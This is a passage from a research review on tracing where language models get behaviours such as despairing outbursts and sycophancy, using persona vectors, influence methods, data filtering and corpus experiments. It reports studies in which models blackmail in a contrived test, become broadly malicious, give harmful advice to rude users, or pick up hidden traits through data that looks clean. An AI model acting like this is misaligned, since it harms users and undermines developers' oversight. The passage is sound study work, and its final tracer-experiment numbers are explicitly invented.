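| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times |

These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the two slower methods need, so the real gap is larger. At this speed, even vector filter would take nearly two years to score a billion documents, so using it on a pretraining corpus would still require scoring only a sample or splitting the work across many machines.

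A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale, but the results suggest that the method that takes the least compute can be good enough for ordinary data.

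All these experiments concern fine-tuning. But the suspected text is mostly in the pretraining corpus, and a trait direction may not exist yet when the model is trained on a given document.

### Trait directions appear early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions representing four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and let the model continue a story about what Alex would do. They kept only the continuations that a judge rated as coherent and as expressing the trait.

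Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method doesn't work until the model can write coherent text. The direction for humour took much longer to appear and was still weak at the end. Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, although DPO had made evil and sycophancy harder to bring out. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results from its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

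If self-deprecation follows the same pattern as evil, the model may need very little text to form a direction for it. The first 0.22% of a well-mixed corpus contains only about 0.22% of its frustrated posts. A filter that caught 99 of every 100 such posts would still leave 1% of them, which could be more than enough for the direction to form, even without the examples in novels and diaries. But the model could learn to activate that direction after a failed build much later than it forms the direction itself.

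The directions also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. Scoring every document with the finished model's direction could therefore give inaccurate scores to documents from early in pretraining, so it would be worth repeating the scoring with directions from a few earlier checkpoints.

### Sycophancy as a template

Yang and colleagues used their direction to look for the source of sycophancy, which many researchers attribute to preference training. They first used three benchmarks to measure how sycophantic the three models were at every training stage. After SFT, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

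They then scored samples of the training data. For an example x, the score is

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂,

where ā(x) is the average activation over the example and μ is the average over all the sampled data for that model. For chat data, only the assistant's replies count. The averages for each stage were as follows, with positive numbers meaning more sycophantic than the model's average training example.

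| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | SFT | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.020 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | −0.021 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 | none | +0.014 | +0.001 |

Llama's pretraining corpus is private, so the Tülu figure for pretraining comes from substitute web and maths text.

SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the exposure to sycophancy comes from SFT, but they also say that the scores alone can't establish causes.

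The same procedure would work for self-deprecation in OLMo 3, with outbursts and calm admissions in place of the multiple-choice pairs. Like influence functions, it doesn't require OLMo to produce outbursts. It also takes fairly little compute. Scoring the more than 11,000 texts sampled for SmolLM3 took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues also report the share of examples with extreme scores. For outbursts, that share would matter more than the average score, because despairing posts are probably rare.

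With preference pairs, one can also subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. For sycophancy, this difference was positive in all three models. A positive difference for self-deprecation would suggest that preference training favours it, which would support the rewarded-apology explanation.

But the template has three problems. First, pretraining documents are plain text and SFT examples are chats, and subtracting a single average from both does not remove differences caused by format. The low pretraining scores may therefore be weak evidence of how much sycophancy the corpus contains. Second, the number of examples is a poor measure of their effect, since a few hundred preference pairs made Gemma far calmer. Third, reinforcement learning data contain no responses to score. OLMo 3's largest rise on a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during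 reinforcement learning, so scoring the data would have missed it.

### Sadness, apologies and other people's despair

A direction for self-deprecation may instead be a direction for misery. A researcher who had extracted the direction from the pain experiments by mistake would still have seen the self-insults needed to pass the steering check. Researchers therefore need to combine steering with tests on text that has only some features of an outburst. The invented sentences below could all follow the same failed build.

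| Test sentence | What the direction may track if the score is high |
|---|---|
| "I've been close to tears all evening." | Sadness |
| "I sincerely apologise for this unacceptable error." | Apology |
| "This compiler is garbage." | Anger at anything |
| "I missed an error in the macro." | Any admission of fault |
| "Tom called himself an idiot and went home." | Self-insults by other people |

If apologies score high, the easiest remedy is to extract the direction again with polite apologies in place of calm admissions, so that apology cancels out. Another is to extract a separate direction for apology, u, scale it to length 1, and subtract the overlap:

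v′ = v − (v · u) u.

If v also has length 1 and its cosine similarity with u is 0.8, v′ has length 0.6. The researcher then has to repeat the steering check, because v′ may no longer affect the model's writing.

Text about other people is harder to exclude. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction from dialogue and from narration, and tested each version on the other kinds of text. The direction from narration raised evil in dialogue by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the direction from dialogue. The model seems to represent stories about malicious people and lines spoken by them similarly. A novel about a man who considers himself a failure could therefore score as high as a programmer's own post. The borrowed-style and despairing-character explanations differ on this point, so someone would have to read the top documents and label who wrote them.

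Some high-scoring datasets have no obvious connection with the trait. For OLMo 3, the dataset that scored highest for sycophancy consists of maths problems about invented people. In a typical one, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his herd to check a news report. For SmolLM3, the top dataset was a set of summaries, including one in which "Michael is pleased with the progress". Yang and colleagues note that the top datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words. Very short answers also received extreme scores, which would be a problem for one-line code comments.

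### Activating a direction without teaching the behaviour

Even a perfect direction would measure only what a document contains, which can differ greatly from what a model learns from it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Knowingly Wrong*. They took 12 facts that a model believed and generated two sets of question-and-answer pairs asserting the same false version of each. They generated one set by instructing a model to assert the falsehoods and the other by describing a world in which the falsehoods were true. They then removed these prompts and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set.

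The set from the imagined world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two sets had similar projections onto all eight persona vectors that the researchers tried, including the one for evil. The projections distinguished false answers from true ones but didn't predict which set would cause more misalignment. A despairing forum post and a counsellor's article that quotes one could likewise have similar projections but quite different effects on a model.

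Training data can also strengthen a trait without displaying it. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, maths mistakes made Qwen more evil even though they contained nothing malicious, and the vector filter sometimes missed them. If polite apologies in fine-tuning data taught Gemini to grovel, they might also score low for self-deprecation.

Vector filter favours the imitation account because it ranks despairing posts near the top of any corpus that contains them, whether or not they had any effect on the model. Finding them there is therefore not evidence that they caused the outbursts. Concept Influence could produce a different result, because it estimates how training on a document changes the model. A fairer test would use vector filter to select high-scoring posts, add a random sample of low-scoring documents and polite apologies, and rank them all with Concept Influence. If the apologies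 ranked above the despairing posts, that would count against the imitation account.

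## Changing the fine-tuning data and retraining

Of the ways to test a suspected cause directly, changing a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it takes the least compute. A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so a researcher can remove the suspicious examples, repeat only this stage and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. This measures the difference between two models, which influence scores and trait directions only estimate. One such experiment measured despair in a version of Gemini.

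Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal post by its interpretability team, gives a reason to start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The two groups scored very similarly on tests of cheating, refusals and ethical dilemmas, and on 50,000 real user prompts, so reinforcement learning seems to contribute little to these behaviours in Gemini. One commenter suggested that Google may just be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. Another asked how much SFT adds to what pretraining has already produced. The comparison can't show this, because every model in it had been through both pretraining and SFT.

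### Seven reasons a filter might fail

Google DeepMind followed this in June 2026 with *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which examines why removing bad examples from SFT data often changes little. It covers three behaviours that Gemini shows after SFT alone but other models don't. One is negative emotion, which the team measured by averaging a judge model's ratings from 0 to 10 on a version of the *Gemma Needs Help* test. The others are date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that it is 2026 when summarising recent documents, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

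The team lists seven hypotheses. The table applies each of them to outbursts.

| Hypothesis | What it would mean for outbursts |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter catches "I am a disgrace" but misses slightly anguished apologies, and the model exaggerates them |
| Hidden transmission | A despairing teacher's responses pass on the habit even when they have nothing to do with it |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT data tell the model that it is Gemini, so it behaves like the Gemini described in its pretraining corpus |
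| Persona inferred from SFT | The remaining responses suggest an anxious assistant, and an anxious assistant would despair |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts don't settle how to react to repeated rejection, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts push the model towards despair, however calm the response |
| Trait fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce a despairing model |

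The persona-from-pretraining hypothesis is related to the imitation account. If the corpus were recent enough to include press coverage of the 2025 outbursts, Gemini might be imitating reports of its own behavior.

To choose between the hypotheses, the team compared Gemini's SFT pipeline with OLMo 3's and swapped parts between them. OLMo 3 shows none of the three behaviours after SFT, although the absence of blackmail may be due only to its limited capability.

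1. Train Gemini's base model on OLMo's prompts and OLMo's responses. If a behaviour remains, it was fixed in pretraining, or neither set of prompts settles the matter and the two base models fall back on different habits.
2. Keep OLMo's prompts but have a Gemini model write the responses. If the behaviour remains, Gemini's own prompts aren't needed to produce it.
3. If the behaviour appears with Gemini's responses but not with OLMo's, the responses are the cause. The team can then mix the two sets to find out which responses matter.

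Exchanging responses avoids the group effects that can make influence functions inaccurate, because researchers can replace thousands of responses at once while keeping the prompts the same.

### One student and four sets of responses

The main experiment used one student model, Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining only, and one set of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from OLMo's SFT data. The responses came from four sources: OLMo's original data (written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team included Kimi and GLM to check that the results weren't specific to OLMo's data.

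Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the other models had. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come largely from the responses. Students tended to score high where their teachers did, though they doubted the date less and blackmailed more than their teachers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to OLMo's, but did not change significantly with the model that wrote the responses. This is weak evidence against the explanation that Gemini's despair comes from a despairing teacher model. Google DeepMind notes that OLMo's prompts may not determine how a model behaves under repeated rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered each prompt in a single attempt, so it probably had little reason to despair. The cause could be a gap in Gemini's own prompts, frustrated responses that Gemini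 writes only to those prompts, or both. Google DeepMind did not investigate further.

A further comparison matters more for the imitation account. OLMo's base model, trained on OLMo's data, showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's base model trained on the same data. In the notation used earlier, where R(C, T) is the rate of outbursts for pretraining corpus C and post-training T,

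R(Gemini's corpus, OLMo's SFT) > R(OLMo's corpus, OLMo's SFT),

with the average emotion score standing in for the rate. Something about Gemini's pretraining therefore makes it more prone to despair, even with SFT data that leave OLMo calm. *Gemma Needs Help* found hardly any such difference between the base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, but its base models were continuing partly written replies, which is a different test.

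The suspected text could account for this difference if Google's corpus contains more of it or Google's filters remove less. Many other differences between the two models could also account for it, including size, architecture and probably how well they keep track of a long conversation. The result shows that the pretrained model matters. This is consistent with the imitation account but doesn't favour it over other explanations, such as a corpus with more novels.

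### Dropping prompts and swapping responses

The team then examined date confusion and blackmail more closely. In the first runs, it randomly gave each prompt either its OLMo or its Gemini response. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data. Blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini responses, but the results were noisier.

Next, the team sorted the 10,000 prompts by what Gemini's and OLMo's responses contained. A judge model marked 734 prompts where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, 540 where one included role-play, 210 where one was a refusal, and 2,327 where one mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. A fifth group contained 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix that Gemini or OLMo had refused. For most groups, the team trained four models. Two used OLMo's responses for the prompts outside the group, and two used Gemini's. Within each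 pair, the team swapped the responses to the group's prompts for one model and dropped those prompts for the other.

The date group shows the pattern most clearly:

- With Gemini's responses on these 734 prompts and OLMo's on the other 9,266, the model doubted the date.
- With OLMo's responses on the 734 and Gemini's on the rest, the date confusion disappeared.
- With the 734 prompts dropped and Gemini's responses on the rest, almost nothing changed.

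Blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts. In both cases, a small group of responses was enough to cause the behaviour, and replacing them stopped it, but deleting them didn't. Replacement responses show the model a different way to behave in that situation, whereas after a deletion it still draws on the thousands of other Gemini responses. Google DeepMind mentions the same result for negative emotion in Gemini's own SFT data, where similar behaviour still appeared after the team had removed the examples, but it gives no figures.

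This may be why 280 preference pairs made Gemma so much calmer in *Gemma Needs Help*. Each pair supplied a calm answer for exactly the situation in which Gemma despairs, so the training worked more like replacing data than deleting it. For the same reason, a test of whether Gemini's outbursts come from its SFT data, which only Google can run, should replace the responses to repeated failure with a calm model's responses, because deleting them could easily give a false negative.

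A list of suspect training data may miss the cause if it includes only examples that resemble the behavior. Gemini's responses to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts made up less than 1% of the data but increased blackmail, even though the team had selected the prompts because Gemini or OLMo refused them, not because they resembled blackmail.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post questioned whether these traits are peculiar to Google's models. The commenter reported some quick tests in which Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model of similar size did.

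The team's next post, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that filtering the training data reduced two habits only modestly. The team had fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations, more than 20% of which opened by validating the user's emotions. Removing those conversations and retraining reduced such openings in the model's replies from 26% to 20%. The same procedure reduced how often the model agreed or disagreed with the user in the first sentence from 52% to 41%. Some of what remained may be how the model wrote before it was trained on any synthetic data.

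### A public dataset with the same problem

Another filtering experiment used OLMo 3 7B, whose SFT data is public. The researchers took the checkpoint from the end of mid-training and trained it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT set. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Then they picked behaviours that had become more common, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type and refusing requests. They tested each behaviour with its own set of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

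For each behaviour, they ranked all 25,000 examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a trait direction and a judge model that read every example. They removed the top 10% and retrained, then did the same with the top 25% in a second round. This generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random, and often worked worse. Refusal was the main exception.

The ranking methods had some value. To check them, the researchers mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model broadly malicious. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

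| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trait direction | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC, the method with the best theoretical basis, did little better than chance here. The activation method compares each example's effect on the model's activations with the change that SFT made. It removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so the examples it removed evidently contributed more to it.

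Two further experiments suggest why the same methods worked when half the data had an obvious fault but failed on ordinary SFT data. Training on coding problems alone brought out many of the same behaviours, including ones unrelated to code. When the researchers removed every bold marker from the training data, the model still used bold type as often as before. Their best guess is that SFT mostly switches the model into an assistant-like mode that already contains these habits. OLMo 3's mid-training data include an earlier set of assistant conversations, which Ai2 adapted to make the SFT data, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn the habits before SFT.

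To test whether the behaviours existed before SFT, the researchers cut off the fully trained model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained checkpoint continue. In most cases, the checkpoint produced the behaviour too. Only refusing and validating feelings seemed to come from SFT. Validating feelings is therefore the most worrying case for anyone hoping to filter out despair, because the filters couldn't remove it even though SFT had apparently taught it.

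One commenter tried to replicate the bold-type experiment and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. He also couldn't reproduce the original rise in bold type, from 29% before SFT to 96% after it. His pre-SFT checkpoint already used bold in 69% of answers, possibly because his questions were different. Another commenter pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles its SFT data, so removing examples from the SFT set alone leaves similar ones in place. The researchers had anticipated this and repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. From that checkpoint, training on a narrow slice of the data differed more from training on all of it than it did after mid-training. They agreed with a third commenter that their result isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data.

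The experiment was also small, with one model, 1% of the data and a limited form of training. It still shows that a filter can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the training data caused the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a milder version of the same difficulty. Its researchers planted traits in a model's SFT and DPO data, so the source was certain, and filtering individual tokens was less reliable when the trait was broad and diffuse. Despair after failure is probably such a trait, since it can take thousands of forms.

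### A filter that worked on OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) removed most of a harmful behaviour from OLMo 2 7B by filtering its preference data. Nobody had planted the behaviour. The model refused harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it still refused them on their own, but complied with about 7% when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

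They traced this with a direction v, extracted in the same way as a trait direction, from 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour. It contrasts the DPO model's harmful responses with the SFT model's harmless ones. Each preference pair d has a vector too,

v(d) = ā(p_d, preferred answer) − ā(p_d, rejected answer),

where ā is the average activation over the answer in the SFT model. This vector shows the direction in which training on the pair pushes the model, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity between v(d) and v.

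Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs, then removed the highest-ranked ones or switched their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. After each change, they reran the whole DPO stage. The table shows the share of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Switched 3,000 | Switched 12,000 | Switched 30,000 |
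|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Activation vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Judge model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the activation vector cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. The reduction from filtering is convincing because random removal changed so little. The reduction from switching is harder to interpret, since switching 30,000 random labels already cut the behaviour by 35%, perhaps by weakening preference training in general. Scores on school maths problems also fell from 72.5% to about 68–69%, whichever pairs the researchers switched.

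Switching a bad pair not only removes its push towards compliance, as deleting it would, but also pushes the model the other way. If the effects of separate pairs added up, switching would therefore always work at least as well as removal. With the activation vector, switching worked worse than removal at 3,000 and 12,000 pairs and better only at 30,000, so the effects evidently don't add up.

Filtering may have worked here and failed on SFT data for several reasons. The behaviour was almost absent before DPO, so the model had to learn it from the preference data, whereas most of the OLMo 3 behaviours existed before SFT. The data left after filtering also differed. Here, the top-ranked pairs were mostly mistakes, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, and removing them left correct pairs that teach the model to refuse. When Google DeepMind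 dropped some of Gemini's responses, the remaining ones came from the same model and had the same tendencies. Refusal may also just be unusually easy to change by filtering, since both successes with ordinary post-training data concern it.

Gemma's outbursts meet the first condition at least partly, because post-training made them more frequent. Whether they meet the second depends on Google's preference data. A filter should work if a minority of pairs favour abject apology and the rest favour composure, but removing the worst 30,000 pairs might achieve little if most of them slightly favour the humbler answer.

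The same dataset could be used to test whether despair comes from a teacher model. Twenty models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, and Xiao and Aranguri found that answers from a few of them, including InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma, were heavily over-represented among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Removing all the data from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful responses to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a ranking that used the 150 prompt vectors separately. For outbursts, a researcher could rank the pairs along a direction for self-deprecation and see whether Gemma's answers were over-represented again. OLMo is calm, so some exposure to Gemma's answers is not enough to cause outbursts, at least when the requests are ordinary.

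Ideally, the model that computes the ranking should also be the one that is retrained. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fine-tuning data that make models broadly malicious. Influence scores from one model family helped to filter the data for another, but less well than within the same family. A ranking that OLMo produces from Gemma's outbursts would therefore be useful for choosing candidate examples, but a poor basis for concluding that Gemma's data did not cause the outbursts.

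### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter that removed every despairing sentence might still not remove the cause. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a trait from training data that have no visible connection with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) summarises their finding that a teacher model can pass on a trait through meaningless data such as number sequences, if the two models share a base model.

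A typical experiment begins with two copies of a model, called teachers. Researchers give one teacher a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, with a system prompt or a little fine-tuning. Both teachers then continue lists of numbers. A filter discards any output that mentions the trait or isn't in the required format, as *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes. Two fresh copies of the model, called students, then train on the remaining numbers, one on those from the teacher with the trait and the other on those from the teacher without it. If the first student likes the animal more than the second does, it must have picked up the preference from the numbers.

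A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters θ₀, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ₀ + εΔ, with ε small. On any prompt, the outputs of the two models then differ by about εJΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

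ηε JᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this movement with Δ is ηε |JΔ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started from different parameters, Δ would mean something different in it and the argument would fail.

The calculation covers one small step and does not predict how a particular behaviour will change. The behaviour can move the other way, as it did in *A balloon effect* (2026). Each teacher in that study preferred one of two animals, such as ravens or snails. The researchers replaced every number the teacher had chosen with a fixed schedule, so the teacher could vary only the commas, the spacing, the number of items and where the list stopped. Even then, the students differed according to their teacher, but in the opposite direction to its preference. This happened in all five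 raven and snail runs, while another pair of animals showed little or no effect.

Google DeepMind thinks subliminal learning is unlikely to explain its results, because Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started from different random weights. That seems right for the strict form of subliminal learning, but a related effect called phantom transfer, which Andrew Draganov and colleagues described in 2026, doesn't require the same starting weights. In their experiments, a teacher with a hidden attitude answered ordinary requests, and students from other model families picked up the attitude even after the researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset. People disagree about whether this is mysterious. Every answer may lean very slightly towards the attitude, in a way that a human expert in the subject could detect.

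*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses this design for acting distressed, a behaviour close to an outburst. GPT-4.1, instructed to act distressed, answered 51,991 everyday prompts. One filter removed every answer containing a forbidden keyword. GPT-5-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for explicit, implicit or subliminal signs of distress, and only answers with an average rating of zero were kept. The training set was a random sample of 150 of these. To test outbursts, a researcher could train one student on filtered answers from a distressed teacher and another on a calm teacher's answers to the same prompts, then repeatedly tell both that they are wrong. If the first gave more despairing replies, a distressed teacher would be a possible source of the outbursts even when the training data look calm.

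If Google filtered out the frustrated responses from Gemini's SFT set and the outbursts continued, the remaining responses could still be the cause. The filter might have missed mild examples, or the responses might have an influence that no reader would notice. The result therefore wouldn't show that the outbursts come from pretraining on text by frustrated programmers. Replacing all the responses with those of a calm, unrelated model is a much better test, because it removes both the visible and the hidden influence.

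### Adding stories about people

Since removing text is an unreliable test, a researcher can instead add text and see whether the behaviour appears. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), Jorio Cocola and colleagues investigate whether an AI assistant picks up behaviour from stories about people, which is very close to what the imitation account claims.

The researchers generated 6,000 short stories in which one character asks another for advice on everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 5,900 of them, both characters stay polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Each training example paired a user's request for a story with the story. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples and then tested it in ordinary conversations on unrelated topics, with another model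 playing the user.

The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude and in none when the user stayed polite. With rude users, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning gave harmful advice in 0.3% of conversations, and a version trained only on the benign stories did so in 0.9%. A hundred stories had therefore taught the model a conditional habit, although they made up only 1.7% of the data and none of them mentioned an AI. An outburst is the same kind of habit, triggered by a failure or a rejection instead of an insult.

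A second experiment shows that a model can pick up a trait that its training text only implies. In one set of 4,000 stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at dislike with details such as fingers pausing mid-keystroke and air that seems to thicken. In another set, the body language suggests pleasure. The researchers discarded any story whose narration stated the preference outright. They fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on each set and asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after the stories of pleasure and 16% after the stories of dislike, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The preference extended to logic puzzles, which hadn't appeared in the stories.

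A model might learn to express despair from a novel in which a programmer silently puts his head in his hands, and searching the corpus for self-insults would miss that passage.

The researchers also tested which characters influence the model most. They combined 4,000 stories about helpful characters with 4,000 about a contrasting type. When told not to do something, the helpful characters start talking about bees and the others about crows. These arbitrary reactions work as tracers, because a model that brings up bees after being told "don't" is very unlikely to have learned to do so elsewhere. The researchers swapped the tracers in a second dataset in case bees are easier to learn.

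Kimi K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When the contrasting characters were instead polite people asking for help, the rates were closer, at about 30% and 20%. The paper calls this the affinity effect, in which the assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it preferred the dismissive characters' tracer, so it had learned both tracers. A base model fine-tuned on the same stories behaved broadly similarly.

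A developer who patiently explains a bug on a question site and then calls himself an idiot resembles an AI assistant far more than a gamer shouting at his teammates does. If the affinity effect also operates in pretraining, despair from helpful, articulate people like the developer would have the most influence, and gamers' outbursts would matter less than their number suggests.

### Tracers for despairing developers

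The tracer method could test this directly. The design below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

The stories would feature two kinds of developer, one helpful and patient with colleagues and the other abrasive. Each kind would get 4,000 stories. In half of them, the code works the first time and nobody despairs. In the other half, the developer despairs after a colleague reports that the third fix has failed too. The helpful developer's outburst always includes the phrase "as much use as a wax kettle", and the abrasive one's always includes "as much use as a paper anchor". A second dataset would swap the two phrases.

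The researcher then fine-tunes a calm model on each dataset, with several random seeds, and tests each resulting model on coding tasks where every attempt fails and on others where attempts succeed. A judge rates each reply for frustration, and a text search finds the phrases. Suppose the results on failing tasks are as follows.

| Dataset | Helpful developers' phrase | Abrasive developers' phrase |
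|---|---|---|
| First | wax kettle, 24% | paper anchor, 8% |
| Phrases swapped | paper anchor, 18% | wax kettle, 10% |

Averaged over the two datasets, the helpful developers' phrase appears in 21% of conversations and the abrasive developers' phrase in 9%, a difference of 12 points. The kettle phrase averages 17% and the anchor phrase 13%, so the kettle phrase is a little easier to learn, but swapping the phrases between the two groups of developers cancels out that advantage.

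Researchers would need to count three kinds of reply separately. Despair that includes a phrase from the stories must have come from them. Despair without such a phrase may be an existing habit that the stories brought out, or a more general lesson the model drew from them. A phrase from the stories in an otherwise calm reply suggests that the model has learned a verbal tic but not a disposition to despair. For comparison, researchers should train another model on stories in which the developers use the same phrases cheerfully.

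Changing the occupation in the stories would help to show whether the model imitates programmers in particular or anyone who despairs. A third set of stories could follow violinists who despair after failed auditions and use a phrase of their own. If that phrase turns up in failing coding sessions nearly as often as the developers' phrases, the model has learned about despairing people in general. Removing frustrated programmers' writing from a corpus would then make little difference, because the model would learn the same thing from diaries and novels.

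The stories should also appear as plain forum posts and commit messages, mixed with ordinary text at one part in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The existing evidence is weaker for diluted stories. In *Story Imprinting*, simple triggered behaviours persisted when the stories were mixed with ordinary chats, but the tracers transferred much less to the base model when the mixture resembled pretraining data.

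### Text that can cause a trait and text that did

Suppose that the experiment succeeded and the fine-tuned model despaired like the wax-kettle developers. This would show that the rate of outbursts rises when someone adds a set of stories D:

R(C + D, T) > R(C, T).

The imitation account is about removing the suspected text S instead:

R(C − S, T) < R(C, T).

Neither inequality implies the other. A model that can learn despair from developers' writing may still have learned it from something else.

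Some evidence suggests that other kinds of text would pass the same test. In the work on positive traits, Google DeepMind trained Gemini on examples in which the assistant asks for clarification when a question is vague. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Polite apologies could have a similar effect if the fine-tuning data contained too many of them. The tracer experiment therefore also needs a model trained on developers who apologise courteously after every failure. If that model started to grovel as well, both kinds of text would be able to produce outbursts, and the experiment would not favour either explanation.

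The order of training differs too. The stories were added after all the usual post-training, whereas Gemini was trained on the suspected text during pretraining, before later stages that could have weakened or strengthened its effect. Text that changes a model's behavior when added at the end of training might have no effect at the beginning. The suspected text mattered only if leaving it out from the start would have changed the model's behavior, and fine-tuning a model already trained on that text can't show this.

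## Training small models with and without the suspected text

A direct test of the imitation account requires a corpus ablation. A researcher pretrains one model from scratch with the suspected text and another without it, gives both the same post-training, and checks whether the second model produces fewer self-deprecating outbursts.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for frustrated posts by developers or gamers. A search of preprints found none, although one could have appeared on a blog, and AI companies may have run their own privately. The closest experiments instead removed discussions of AI, dangerous biology, whole categories of text, or grammatical constructions.

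### Removing what people write about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because their training data describe AI systems that misbehave. Like the hypothesis about self-deprecating outbursts, this one attributes a behaviour to imitation, but the behaviour and the suspected text are different. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

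The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text that discussed AI or mentioned intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. They trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

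The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning harmful or against the developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
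|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

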